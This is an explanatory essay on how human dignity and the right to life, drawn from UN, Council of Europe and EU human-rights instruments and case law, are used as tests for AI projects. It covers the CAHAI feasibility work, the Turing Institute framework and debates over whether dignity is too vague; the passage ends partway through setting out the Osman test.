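# Human Dignity and the Right to Life as Tests for AI Projects

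## The human-rights instruments and how AI principles came to use them

Human dignity is the worth every person has for being human, whatever their rank, usefulness or conduct. The right to life is the legal guarantee that no one may kill a person arbitrarily and that the law will protect people against lethal danger. Governments wrote both into the human-rights texts that followed the Second World War. In 2020 and 2021, the Council of Europe and the Alan Turing Institute turned these two principles into tests for artificial intelligence (AI) projects. Under these tests, a project should respect life and dignity, and people should be told when they are dealing with a machine and be able to refuse if the interaction would harm their dignity.

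The tests apply to developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them on or with people. The older human-rights texts behind the tests are mostly laws for states, and their legal force varies considerably.

### Four texts and their legal force

The oldest instrument is the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, which the United Nations General Assembly proclaimed by resolution on 10 December 1948 as "a common standard of achievement for all peoples and all nations". Such a declaration is a political commitment. Governments vote for it but do not ratify it, and no court hears complaints under it. Many lawyers hold that some of its content has since become customary law, which is unwritten law based on the settled practice of states. The declaration has mostly had its influence through treaties, more than seventy of which refer to it in their preambles. A treaty binds only the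 states that ratify it.

The drafters always meant a treaty to follow. In *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, a 2008 introductory note, Tomuschat recalls that there was general agreement from the outset that a proclamation alone would not shape individuals' lives. After eighteen years, the General Assembly adopted the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, without a dissenting vote, and it entered into force in 1976. Each party undertakes "to respect and to ensure" the rights in it. A Human Rights Committee of eighteen independent members examines states' reports and, where a state has also ratified an additional protocol, complaints from individuals.

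The Committee's conclusions are not legally binding, as Tomuschat points out, although states are supposed to follow them in good faith. The United States has declared that the ICCPR is not self-executing, so American courts will not apply it without further legislation. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026), 175 states were parties to the ICCPR in March 2026 and 116 had accepted the complaints procedure. At that session the Committee found violations in all 34 of the complaints it decided on the merits. It had been unable to hold its previous autumn session because the UN was short of money, and it warned that it could not fully carry out its mandate unless funding improved.

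The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 is a treaty among the members of the Council of Europe, a body separate from the European Union. The Council has 46 members, according to its *ECHR Toolkit*, a guide for officials. In Article 1 of the official text, the Council of Europe's *Human Rights (Convention)* (1950), these states promise to "secure to everyone within their jurisdiction" the rights that follow. A person who has exhausted the courts at home can bring a case against the state before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and the state must comply with the judgment.

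The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union is the most recent of the four. The EU institutions proclaimed it in 2000, and since December 2009 it has had the same legal force as the EU's founding treaties. It binds those institutions, as well as the member states when they implement EU law. National courts and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg apply it. Its first article declares human dignity inviolable.

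### Kinds of right and kinds of duty

Lawyers sort rights by how far a state may limit them. In guidance for public officials, the Council of Europe calls a right unqualified if it cannot be balanced against the needs of other people or the general public interest. Some unqualified rights, such as the right to liberty, still have listed exceptions. Those with no exceptions, such as freedom from torture, are absolute. A qualified right, such as the right to private life, can give way to the rights of others or the public interest.

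Under these definitions, the right to life is unqualified but not absolute. Article 2 of the Convention, as quoted on the EU rights agency FRA's page *European Convention on Human Rights*, excuses a death that results from force "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: defending someone against unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape, and quelling a riot. It also has an exception for the death penalty, which later protocols removed for the states that ratified them. Article 6 of the ICCPR forbids "arbitrary" deprivation of life and does not list permitted purposes. Under Article 4, a state may not suspend that protection even in an emergency that threatens the nation. So a public authority that uses AI cannot justify a killing by its benefits to others, although it can sometimes justify an intrusion on privacy that way.

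Human-rights law also distinguishes between negative and positive obligations. A negative obligation requires the state not to violate a right, while a positive obligation requires it to protect the right, including against private parties. For example, the police must not shoot without necessity, and the state must also have and enforce laws against homicide. The article on life in each treaty suggests a positive obligation, since it requires the law to protect the right. The positive obligation matters more for AI because private companies build so many of the systems.

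### The Council of Europe's list

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, where the Council of Europe's member governments make decisions, set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. CAHAI responded with the *Feasibility Study*, dated 17 December 2020.

Guidance on AI at that time consisted largely of voluntary ethics codes. Two consultants, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, had reviewed 116 such documents for the committee. They found that the documents agreed on generic principles but disagreed sharply about what to do in practice. Only a little over half mentioned respect for human rights, and documents from Council of Europe countries referred to dignity more sporadically than those from elsewhere. The committee itself complained that voluntary codes depend entirely on the goodwill of the people applying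 them.

Human-rights law offered a firmer basis. The committee held that the existing instruments already applied to AI, as they apply in every area of life whatever the technology, so there was no legal vacuum. But governments had written them before AI came into wide use, their wording was broad, and the Strasbourg court had not yet decided a case specifically about an AI system. The committee proposed a "translation or concretisation" of existing rights, which could be done in two ways. One was to spell out what a broad right includes. The right to a fair trial, for example, could include a right to inspect and challenge evidence that an AI system produced. The other was to derive duties for developers and deployers from existing rights. The ban on discrimination, for example, could give them a duty to look for unjust bias throughout a system's life and reduce it.

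The committee then set out its principles, of which Inside Privacy's *The Council of Europe Publishes Feasibility Study on Developing a Legal Instrument* counts nine. Human dignity comes first, although a footnote states that the order has no significance. The principles came from the survey of ethics codes and the committee's own discussions, according to the same footnote. The committee thus attached legal rights to principles already in circulation, rather than simply deriving them from the treaties.

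Its reasoning under dignity starts from a strong premise. Dignity is the foundation of all human rights and is itself an absolute right, so it must hold even where a state lawfully restricts some other right. People are therefore to count as "moral subjects", and not as objects for a system to categorise, score, predict or manipulate. From this the committee concluded that it is "essential" for people to know when they are interacting with an AI system, and that they should "in principle" be able to choose not to. It listed three entries as key substantive rights:

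- the right to human dignity, the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention, and the right to physical and mental integrity;
- the right to be informed that one is interacting with an AI system and not with a human being, in particular when confusion is likely and can affect dignity (the right to know);
- the right to refuse interaction with an AI system whenever it can adversely affect human dignity (the right to refuse).

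The committee gave more support for the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system than for the right to refuse to do so. For the right to know, it cited earlier Council of Europe guidelines on AI and data protection and proposed a matching duty for states to require deployers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system wherever confusion may arise. It cited no precedent for the right to refuse, and the duties it listed under dignity do not include offering people a way to opt out. The closest is a duty to reserve certain tasks for humans where having a machine do them would risk violating dignity. The Feasibility Study also lists the right to life a second time, under the prevention of harm.

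A month later, the committee's staff and experts had the list ready for public comment. The Council of Europe's *Draft questionnaire for the multi-stakeholder consultation* (2021) copies it closely, including a stray footnote number in the middle of the right to know. Respondents were to tick yes, no or no opinion on whether each entry was relevant to a future legal framework. Because dignity, life and integrity shared one entry, respondents could not endorse the right to life while doubting the right to dignity. Under human autonomy, the draft has a separate entry for the opportunity to choose contact with a human being "rather than a robot". This comes close to the right to refuse, and its place under another heading suggests that dignity was only one possible basis for the claim.

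### From the list to a project team's table

The Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, worked from the same material. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that they took much of the content of their introductory primer for the Council of Europe, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, from the Feasibility Study. In the same year the institute produced the Turing proposal, a framework for assessing AI systems against human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Early in the process, the project team reads through a long table of principles, rights and legal sources to find out which rights its system might affect.

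The row on dignity repeats the committee's three entries almost word for word, with one substantive change. The right to know no longer includes the closing qualification about confusion and dignity, so it reads as a right to be informed in every case. The legal sources are listed beside the three entries, with links for the team. The last column below shows which provisions the institute chose from each text.

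| Text | Main provisions on dignity | Provision on life | Cited in the Turing proposal's row on dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | Preamble, Articles 1, 22 and 23 | Article 3 | Preamble |
| ICCPR | Preamble, Article 10 (people in detention) | Article 6 | Article 6 |
| European Convention | None in the main text; preamble of Protocol 13, on the death penalty | Article 2 | Article 2 |
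| EU Charter | Article 1 | Article 2 | Articles 1 and 2 |

The institute's selection is a little odd. It included the preamble of the Universal Declaration but neither Article 1, on equal dignity, nor Article 3, on life. It also left out the preamble of the ICCPR, where the parties recognise that all the rights in the treaty "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person", though it included that treaty's article on life. More important for a project team, the table links the sources to the row as a whole and doesn't show which article supports which demand, apart from the reference to Article 2 of the European Convention beside the right to life.

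None of the cited provisions mentions machines, so each demand needs an argument to connect it to the law. For life the argument is short. The law must protect life, the articles do not restrict where the danger comes from, and a faulty AI system can kill. The right to know is harder to support, because one has to show both that letting a person mistake a machine for a human being offends dignity and that the law protects dignity in its own right. The right to refuse is harder still, because it rests on the claim that having to deal with a machine can be an affront even to a person who knows it is a machine. None of the four texts contains a general right to choose who or what one deals with.

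### The 2021 working paper

Governments and experts began to argue about these connections in March 2021, in a subgroup of CAHAI that dealt with human value, dignity, autonomy and freedoms. The Council of Europe's *Outcome from Sub-Working Group 2* (2021), dated 31 March and marked "Restricted", records their discussion. It was compiled in about three weeks from a shared online document, emails and one 75-minute video call. Rival drafts of the same provision appear one after another, with objections and the objectors' initials in the footnotes. CAHAI had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so the members compromised by drafting provisions that could go into a convention, without drafting the convention itself. The paper is good evidence of what particular participants thought, but it does not show what the Council of Europe as a whole had agreed.

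Belgium and Hungary led the subgroup. Estonia, Luxembourg, Spain, Switzerland and Russia, then a member of the Council of Europe, took part in the call, as did Canada, an observer state. So did the data-protection committee that oversees the Council of Europe's Convention 108, and civil-society groups including ALLAI and Homo Digitalis. The conference of international non-governmental organisations supplied the first draft on dignity. Contributors were told to give a reason for each provision and explain its link with existing rights or case law. The December 2020 list had mostly left out these explanations.

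Russia disputed the premise, noting that the Strasbourg court never treats dignity as a particular right under the European Convention and instead uses it as a tool when deciding whether a state has violated some other right. It cited a 2016 blog article on the court's case law, the same article that CAHAI had cited in the Feasibility Study for the view that the Convention implicitly contains a right to dignity. Russia added that even the EU Charter calls dignity inviolable without calling it a right. This point is weak, because the official explanations to the Charter describe dignity as "a fundamental right in itself". Russia was correct about the wording of the other three texts, which invoke dignity but do not list a "right to human dignity".

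During the discussion of dignity, someone at the meeting remarked that the text should take into account states outside Europe that might want to join. Estonia replied that dignity also underlies the Universal Declaration and the later UN conventions, and that a country which rejected it would be rejecting international human-rights standards altogether. This is a sound answer to the charge that dignity is peculiar to Europe, but it does not answer Russia's objection, because a value can underlie every right in a treaty without being a right that a person can invoke on its own.

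The members also disagreed about what to do about issues the existing texts don't cover. The minutes of the 2021 working paper urge caution about "new rights" where interpreting existing ones might be enough. ALLAI accepted the caution but wanted new rights wherever the existing ones left a gap, and named human autonomy and the explanation of AI decisions as candidates. Canada proposed that, for each demand, the drafters first ask whether an existing right covers it and, if so, tie the new wording clearly to that right. If no existing right goes far enough, they should look for other means, such as national legislation or regulation, before creating a right that applies only to AI.

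## What human dignity means and what violates it

Canada's proposal to ask first whether an existing right covers a demand is hard to apply to dignity because the word has several senses. The oldest is about rank. In ancient Rome, *dignitas* set people of high status apart from the common people, as Ulgen recounts in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) calls this status dignity and includes the dignity that people earn through good manners or virtue. Human-rights law relies on intrinsic dignity, which everyone has equally, just for being human. That idea comes mainly from the Christian belief that God created people in his own image and from Immanuel Kant's argument that nobody may treat people merely as a means to an end, because they can reason and set moral rules for themselves.

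If nobody can lose their intrinsic dignity, it isn't obvious how an AI system could violate it. Rueda and colleagues raise this problem and suggest, as a charitable interpretation, that people who complain of a violation usually mean that someone treated a person as if they had no dignity. Germany's constitutional court similarly holds that nobody can take away a person's dignity, but that others can violate the person's claim to respect. The test for an AI project is therefore how the system and the organisation behind it treat people.

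### Ground, right and aid to interpretation

Lawyers use dignity in three ways. Most often they treat it as the reason people have other rights. The preamble of the Universal Declaration calls recognition of inherent dignity and equal rights the foundation of "freedom, justice and peace in the world", and Article 1 says everyone is born free and equal in dignity and rights. The preamble of the ICCPR likewise derives all the rights in the treaty from dignity. People cannot bring a claim before a court or committee under a preamble, but lawyers may use it to interpret the articles that follow.

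Dignity can also be a right in itself. The clearest case among the four texts is Article 1 of the EU Charter: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." Article 10 of the ICCPR is narrower. It obliges states to treat people in detention with humanity and respect for their inherent dignity, which gives detainees an enforceable claim to dignified treatment.

The European Court of Human Rights uses dignity mainly to interpret other rights. The European Convention mentions dignity only in the preamble to Protocol 13. In *S.W. v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a man convicted of raping his wife complained that this had not been a crime in English law when he did it, so his conviction broke the ban on retroactive punishment in Article 7. The court unanimously rejected his complaint because English judges had been narrowing husbands' immunity for years and he could have foreseen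 the change. It added that abandoning the immunity was in keeping with the Convention's basic aims, which it said centre on respect for people's dignity and freedom. Nobody in the case claimed a right to dignity, but the judges used the concept to interpret Article 7 against the man who had brought the case.

In March 2021, Russia denied that dignity is a right in itself, while Estonia defended it as the basis of rights, so they were arguing about different uses of the term. France had read the ICCPR much as Russia did in *Manuel Wackenheim v. France*, which the UN Human Rights Committee decided in 2002. France argued that the treaty does not cover an individual's right to respect as a human being, even though that idea inspired some of its wording, such as the ban on degrading treatment.

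Russia's reading of the EU Charter conflicts with the official explanations that the European Union publishes alongside the articles. These explanations have gained legal weight since September 2000, when the Praesidium of the Convention, the steering group of the body that drafted the Charter, wrote in *Draft Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (2000) that they had "no legal value". *Exploring the Limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* points out that both the EU's founding treaty and the Charter now require "due regard" for them. This does not make the explanations binding, but a court could not simply ignore the explanation of Article 1 because the article itself lacks the word "right".

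The disagreement affected the drafting less than one might expect, because Russia wanted to include dignity. According to the Council of Europe's 2021 working paper, Russia drafted its own article under which states should ensure that the design, development and use of AI systems respect people's dignity. A further sentence allowed deployment only if people were treated as "moral subjects" and their agency was not weakened. Russia wanted to delete this sentence because it lacked legal certainty. The data-protection committee also wanted it deleted, and even Estonia asked whether a ban on weakening human agency at all was too categorical. Canada was concerned that if states had to "ensure" respect for dignity, a single offending system in the private sector could put a state in breach, whatever laws it had passed. These governments could agree that AI should respect dignity, but they had trouble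 writing a duty precise enough to obey.

### The object formula

The best-known attempt at a precise test is the object formula in German constitutional law, under which the state must not turn a person into a mere object. The formula echoes Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. The Feasibility Study drew on the same idea when it contrasted moral subjects with objects that a system scores or manipulates.

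The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* shows how the formula works in an extreme case. In January 2003, a man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank. He landed and gave himself up. Two years later, with that incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. It allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop the attack. Six frequent flyers complained to the court that the Act allowed the state to deliberately kill them for being the victims of a crime.

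The court declared the provision void for two reasons. The constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in this kind of emergency, and shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would violate their right to life, read together with the guarantee of dignity. The judges explained that public authorities may not treat anyone in a way that generally calls into question their status as a subject, by failing to respect the value every human being has. The passengers and crew could not influence what happened to them. If the state killed them "as a means to save others", it would be deciding alone whether they lived, and so would treat them as objects, just as the hijackers did.

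The court considered several arguments for the law. It called the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down if someone hijacks it "an entirely preposterous fiction." It rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be, and because officials on the ground would rarely know for certain what was happening on board. The court also found that calling the passengers part of the weapon denied that they were human. It left open whether citizens could ever have a duty to sacrifice themselves for the community, because the law dealt with air incidents, not attacks aimed at destroying the state. The court said the state must protect the people on the ground, but may use only constitutional means.

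The court never compared the number of people in the plane with the number below. It did weigh the interests at stake for a plane carrying only attackers, and found that shooting it down would not violate their dignity. Attackers have the same dignity as everyone else, but holding them responsible for what they freely choose to do treats them as subjects, and they could avoid being shot down by giving up their plan. The court still struck down the provision for this case, because the federation lacked the power to enact it. So killing someone does not necessarily violate their dignity under the formula. The passengers' case was different because they would die for other people's benefit and had no control over the outcome.

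Both features can be present when an organisation uses AI on people, but processing data about people is very different from firing a missile at them. The court wrote that the duty to respect dignity "generally" rules out treating people as objects, and that judges have to look at each situation. In their primer, Leslie and colleagues wrote that people should not be treated as objects "to be algorithmically scored or manipulated", which seems to imply that scoring alone violates dignity. Yet tax offices, banks and schools have long scored people, and few would call every exam an attack on dignity. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) is more cautious, stating that nobody has yet worked out the criteria needed to apply dignity in assessing AI risks. It suggests one warning sign, a comprehensive personality profile or "super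 score" that implies total surveillance of a person.

The Strasbourg court has used similar language since 1978, when it found in *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* that the applicant's corporal punishment was degrading because the authorities had treated him "as an object" in their power. It went further in *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015). Two members of a family, one of them aged 17, complained that officers at a Brussels police station had slapped each of them once in the face. A chamber of the court had unanimously found no violation of Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, because it thought a single slap by an exasperated officer, though unacceptable, was not severe enough. The Grand Chamber reversed that decision by 14 votes to 3 (Smet, 2015).

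In *Bouyid*, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that any police conduct that diminishes a person's dignity violates Article 3. This applies in particular to force that the person's own behaviour has not made strictly necessary, "whatever the impact on the person in question". Strasbourg Observers (2015) interprets this to mean that the standard does not depend on how the victim experiences the act. Yet the Court also repeated that it may be enough for victims to be humiliated in their own eyes. A person can apparently establish degrading treatment through either the conduct itself or their own sense of humiliation.

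Of these cases, *Bouyid* comes closest to treating dignity as an independent rule, but the applicants still had to bring their claim under Article 3, and the strict standard applies to law-enforcement officers dealing with people in their power. The case would be a much more useful precedent for someone humiliated by a police system than for a customer annoyed by a company's chatbot.

### Three ways to violate dignity

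Another approach is to start from the injuries. Halbertal (2015), in *Three Concepts of Human Dignity*, a lecture at the University of Chicago, explained dignity through three ways in which people violate it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, summarised them as follows and applied them to algorithms:

- **Humiliation** puts a person in a state of helplessness or insignificance, or takes away their control over how others see them.
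- **Instrumentalisation** treats a person as exchangeable and merely a means to an end.
- **Rejection of one's gift** makes a person superfluous and fails to acknowledge their contribution, aspirations and potential.

The Alan Turing Institute's proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), quotes this summary to help project teams understand what dignity involves. Some examples make it easier to judge how much the summary helps.

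Suppose a benefits office uses a model to estimate how likely each claimant is to commit fraud, and investigates those with the highest scores first. Humiliation is the violation of dignity that best fits this case. Aizenberg and van den Hoven argue that opaque and biased decisions leave people helpless, and a claimant who cannot find out why the office suspects her has no say in how it sees her. If she could see the data and reply before the office acted, much of the complaint would disappear, even if her score stayed the same.

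Instrumentalisation is harder to establish. The model treats claimants with the same data as exchangeable, but so does any benefit rule that pays the same amount to everyone with the same income, and most people would call that fair. The German judgment suggests a better place to draw the line, because the hijackers, unlike the passengers, could change what happened to them through their own conduct. A claimant who is scored on something like her neighbourhood, with no chance to respond, is a little closer to the passengers' position, though with far less at stake. The rejection of one's gift has little to do with the claimant, but it might apply to experienced caseworkers whose judgement the office no longer wants.

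When call centre software infers employees' moods from their faces and voices and reports them to a manager, an employee literally loses control over how others see her. She can say she is calm while the manager's screen shows her as angry. This is a problem even when the software is right, because people at work normally decide for themselves which feelings to show. *Bouyid* gives some support for this view, since the judges described the face as the part of the body that expresses a person's individuality and is used to communicate with others. However, they were explaining why a slap is humiliating and did not consider cameras.

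Whether the software also instrumentalises the employee depends on what the manager does with it. Employers always use people's work as a means, and Kant objected only to treating people *merely* as a means. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses a scenario in which a system reduces a human being to a biometric signal and describes part of the danger as a "direct assault on dignity". That description seems fair if the manager reacts to the signal instead of talking to the employee. It would be odd for a similar system that detects a lorry driver's exhaustion and tells him to rest, because the reading is used for his benefit.

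How one judges a care robot depends largely on what one thinks the activity is for. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss a robot that lifts patients out of hospital beds. One purpose of lifting is to get the patient safely into a wheelchair, at the right angle and speed, and a robot may do this very well. But when a human carer lifts the patient, the two also get to know each other, and a patient who trusts a carer is more likely to be honest about symptoms and to take medication. A hospital that considered only safe lifting could lose the second purpose, building trust, without noticing. Aizenberg and van den Hoven suggest dividing the work between people and machines with both purposes in mind.

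Some patients may also find the robot humiliating. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), which combined a review of earlier research with focus groups, gives the example of an elderly person who feels less worthy of human attention because a robot helps with personal tasks. It adds that such perceptions vary across cultures, and they probably vary within a ward too, since another patient might much rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger. If anyone's gift is rejected here, it may be the carer's. Aizenberg and van den Hoven worry that automation could make whole communities of workers superfluous. But washing machines and tractors also made workers superfluous, so without some limit, much ordinary technology would count as rejecting people's gifts.

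Halbertal's categories help a project team notice people it might overlook, such as the caseworker and the carer, and ask what exactly is wrong. They do not determine how much helplessness or exchangeability is too much.

### Is dignity too vague to decide cases?

Critics have long complained that the concept of dignity is vague. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called it useless and argued that it was a vague substitute for respect for people's autonomy. In 2008 the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden compared how courts in different countries use the word. He found that they agree on a minimum core, that every human being has an intrinsic worth which others must respect, but not on what this requires in practice. Neomi Rao's *Three Concepts of Dignity in Constitutional Law* identifies three different conceptions in the decisions of constitutional courts, although judges often write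 as though dignity had one obvious meaning.

Rueda and colleagues brought the objection to AI. They note that the word "dignity" appears six times in the EU's AI Act without a definition, and that writers have invoked dignity both for and against care robots. Their first main complaint is that appeals to dignity arouse strong feelings and can end a discussion before anyone has given a reason. They find it striking how prominent such appeals have been in campaigns against autonomous weapons. Their second is that the word often stands in for something more specific, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of harm, which they would rather people named. The benefits office supports their view, because one could describe nearly everything wrong with its score as secrecy, error or the lack of a chance to reply, without mentioning dignity.

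Green replies in *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?* that a complicated idea can still be useful. He agrees that people should define what they mean by dignity but sees no reason to give up the word. He also thinks Rueda and colleagues mistake a political term for a philosophical one. Governments put dignity at the foundation of human rights after the Second World War to help prevent atrocities, and Green wants critics to show that a replacement would do better before they drop dignity. He somewhat overstates his opponents' position, since they object mainly to vague uses of the word. His argument is a good reason to keep dignity in the preamble of a treaty, but it offers little help to a team deciding whether its fraud model violates anyone's dignity.

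Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, want anyone who uses the word "dignity" to specify which kind they mean, and whether they are talking about what designers do to show respect or about whether users feel respected. Users can fail to feel the respect that designers try to show. For example, a company may copy a feature that one group of customers found respectful, and another group may take it as a sign that nobody thought about them. Researchers have developed survey measures of whether people feel their dignity is respected, in Western countries and in the global South.

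They also reject the idea that autonomy or equality could replace dignity. They compare dignity to socioeconomic status, which depends on income, education and occupation but is not the same as any one of them. A system could likewise give people plenty of autonomy and still treat them unfairly, and measuring autonomy alone would miss the problem. This is a reasonable argument for keeping an overall measure, but a team would still need a way to combine the parts into a verdict.

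The proposal also creates a problem for lawyers. To stop people from using dignity to end conversations, Lamberton and colleagues accept that in some contexts it may rank below other priorities, such as scientific discovery or greater efficiency. But dignity is inviolable under the EU Charter and an absolute right in the Feasibility Study, so neither allows it to rank below efficiency. A team that measures dignity on a survey scale and trades it off against other goals may be doing useful work, but it is applying a different standard from the legal one.

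*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* defends the feature of dignity that Rueda and colleagues dislike. In its account, dignity is a "debate stopper" because people appeal to it to insist that certain justifications, which would use a person as a mere means, are inadmissible. The German court, for example, considered five arguments for shooting down the plane and gave reasons against each, but it refused to accept the lives saved on the ground as a justification for deliberately killing the passengers. Dignity can rule out a justification in this way when nearly everyone agrees that a certain kind of treatment is unacceptable. In the care robot case, people disagree about whether the treatment is disrespectful at all, so the word doesn't help much until someone says what the disrespect consists of.

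Rueda and colleagues also ask whether an idea with Christian and Western roots can serve the whole world. Green replies that every idea comes from somewhere, and that this one spread because people found it useful. Ulgen argues that dignity is a universal moral value and finds versions of it in Hinduism, Confucianism, Islam and the African tradition of ubuntu. Her survey shows that concern for human worth is widespread, but several of the versions she describes depend on piety, ethical conduct or social standing, which makes them closer to status dignity than to the equal worth in the Universal Declaration. Stronger evidence for universality is that governments from all the regions where these traditions are common have accepted human-rights treaties based on equal dignity.

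### When dignity overrides a person's own choice

Dignity protected individuals against the state in the German case, but *Wackenheim* shows that a state can also invoke it against the person whose dignity is at stake. In 1991, Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, began earning his living from "dwarf tossing", a discotheque entertainment in which customers threw him a short distance onto an air bed while he wore protective gear. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge banned one of these events that October. A local administrative court annulled the ban, but in 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, reinstated it. It ruled that dwarf tossing was an affront to human dignity and that respect for dignity was part of public order, which mayors have the power to protect.

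Wackenheim had consented to all of it and wanted to continue. He told the UN Human Rights Committee that there was no work for people with dwarfism in France, that he had lost his job because of the ban, and that dignity consists in having a job. His lawyer asked whether mayors would now become censors of public morality. France answered that the ban acknowledged Wackenheim's right to respect for his dignity, but in the same proceedings France denied that the ICCPR contains such a right.

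In July 2002 the UN Human Rights Committee found no violation, but its decision was narrow. It had declared most of Wackenheim's complaints inadmissible, including the one about private life, which he had not first raised in the French courts. It therefore considered only whether the ban discriminated against people with dwarfism. It decided that the ban did not, because they were the only people capable of being thrown, and it accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public order, "which brings into play considerations of human dignity". The committee did not rule that dignity always outweighs consent, or explain why Wackenheim's own view of his dignity counted for less than the mayor's.

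*"Dwarf Tossing", Human Dignity and Individual Agency*, a commentary on the case, interprets it as showing a deep tension between dignity-centred and agency-centred conceptions of human rights. The official explanation to the EU Charter avoids part of this problem by stating that nobody may use a Charter right to harm the dignity of *another* person. This leaves open whether people may use a right in a way that harms their own dignity.

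The same question arises for AI whenever someone prefers a machine to a person. Imagine a care-home resident who would rather be bathed by a robot than by a member of staff. If respecting her dignity means respecting her choices, the home should let her have the robot. If dignity is a standard she cannot waive, the home might have to withdraw the robot from everyone, including her. The Feasibility Study contains elements of both views. Its right to refuse leaves the decision with the individual, while its duty to reserve certain tasks for human beings would apply whatever the individual preferred.

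## What the right to life requires when AI is involved

A death is usually easier to establish than an affront to dignity. When an AI system plays a part in a death, the difficult questions are who had a duty to prevent it and how much they had to do. The articles on the right to life are only a few lines long, so most of the answers come from courts and committees that have applied them to cases involving police shootings, hospitals and a rubbish tip.

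### "Arbitrarily" and "absolutely necessary"

Article 3 of the Universal Declaration reads in full: "Everyone has the right to life, liberty and security of person." It lists no exceptions and assigns no specific duties to anyone. The ICCPR and the European Convention both require the law to protect life, but the ICCPR forbids taking it "arbitrarily", while the European Convention allows only force that is "absolutely necessary" for one of its listed purposes.

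The UN Human Rights Committee adopted *General comment No. 36*, its detailed but non-binding interpretation of Article 6, in 2018. It explains that the word "arbitrarily" can cover a killing that domestic law authorised, because arbitrariness includes injustice, lack of predictability, a failure of due process, and force that was unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate. So a government could not make a lethal AI system acceptable just by passing a law that permits it. The Committee took the phrase "lack of predictability" from older cases about detention, although it also sounds like a description of machine learning.

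The European standard is worded more strictly, but the two are now close in practice. The Committee accepts intentional killing only where it is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. The European text lists preventing an escape among the permitted purposes for using force, but the Committee rules out lethal force against an escaping prisoner who poses no serious and imminent threat to anyone. The Strasbourg court took a similar view of fugitives in *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005). A gun on a prison wall that fired automatically at anyone climbing over would therefore fail under both treaties, however accurate it was.

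### Killing by the state, and laws against dangerous activities

Lawyers draw four duties from these articles. The state must not kill unlawfully, must have laws that protect life, must act when it knows that a particular person is in danger, and must investigate deaths. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) sets out the case law on each duty. The court's staff wrote the guide, and it does not bind the judges.

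The ban on unlawful killing also covers how officials plan an operation. In *McCann v. the United Kingdom* (1995), soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three IRA members because they believed the three were about to set off a car bomb. The three were unarmed, and there was no bomb in the car. The judges accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them, and did not blame them for firing. But they found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the people running the operation had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

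This matters for any police force that acts on software alerts. If a camera system mistakes a man's tripod for a rifle in a station and alerts armed officers, an officer who shoots him might be able to rely on her honest belief that he was armed. Her superiors would be in a weaker position if they had passed on the alert as fact without finding out how often the system makes that mistake.

The leading case on protective laws is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). In April 1993, methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul, and the refuse buried slum houses below. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of the man who brought the case. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The Grand Chamber found that Turkey had violated Article 2 because officials knew or ought to have known of the danger and did not do enough about it. It found a second violation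 in the criminal proceedings, which had ended in tiny suspended fines for two mayors.

This case and later ones set out in some detail what the law on a dangerous activity must contain. It must cover licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and require everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect the people at risk. It must also give the public access to information about the danger and provide procedures for identifying technical shortcomings and errors by the people responsible. When a state runs or authorises a dangerous activity, its rules and controls must reduce the risk to "a reasonable minimum". If someone still dies, the state is in breach only if those rules or controls were inadequate, and not because of one person's negligence or a chain of unfortunate events alone.

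Xenos observes in *Asserting the Right to Life (Article 2, ECHR)* that governments have traditionally preferred to let industry regulate itself. He presents the positive obligations the court places on states as a response to self-regulation's failure to prevent violations on its own. CAHAI made a similar complaint about voluntary AI ethics codes. The court has applied the duty to protect life to any activity, public or private, in which life may be at stake, so the duty covers AI. How much a state must do depends on the hazard. Software that sets insulin doses, unlike software that recommends films, calls for the kind of licensing and supervision the court described in *Öneryıldız*.

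### The Osman test

The third duty is more personal. Ahmet Osman was a London schoolboy whose teacher, Paul Paget-Lewis, became obsessed with him. The school and the police knew of the obsession, and the police suspected the teacher of vandalising the family's property. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet and killed his father. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the Strasbourg court asked when the police have to step in to protect someone from another person. A state breaches this duty if:

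1. the authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time,
2. of a real and immediate risk to life
3. facing an identified individual or individuals
4. from the criminal acts of another person, and
5. they failed to take measures within their powers which, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid the risk.

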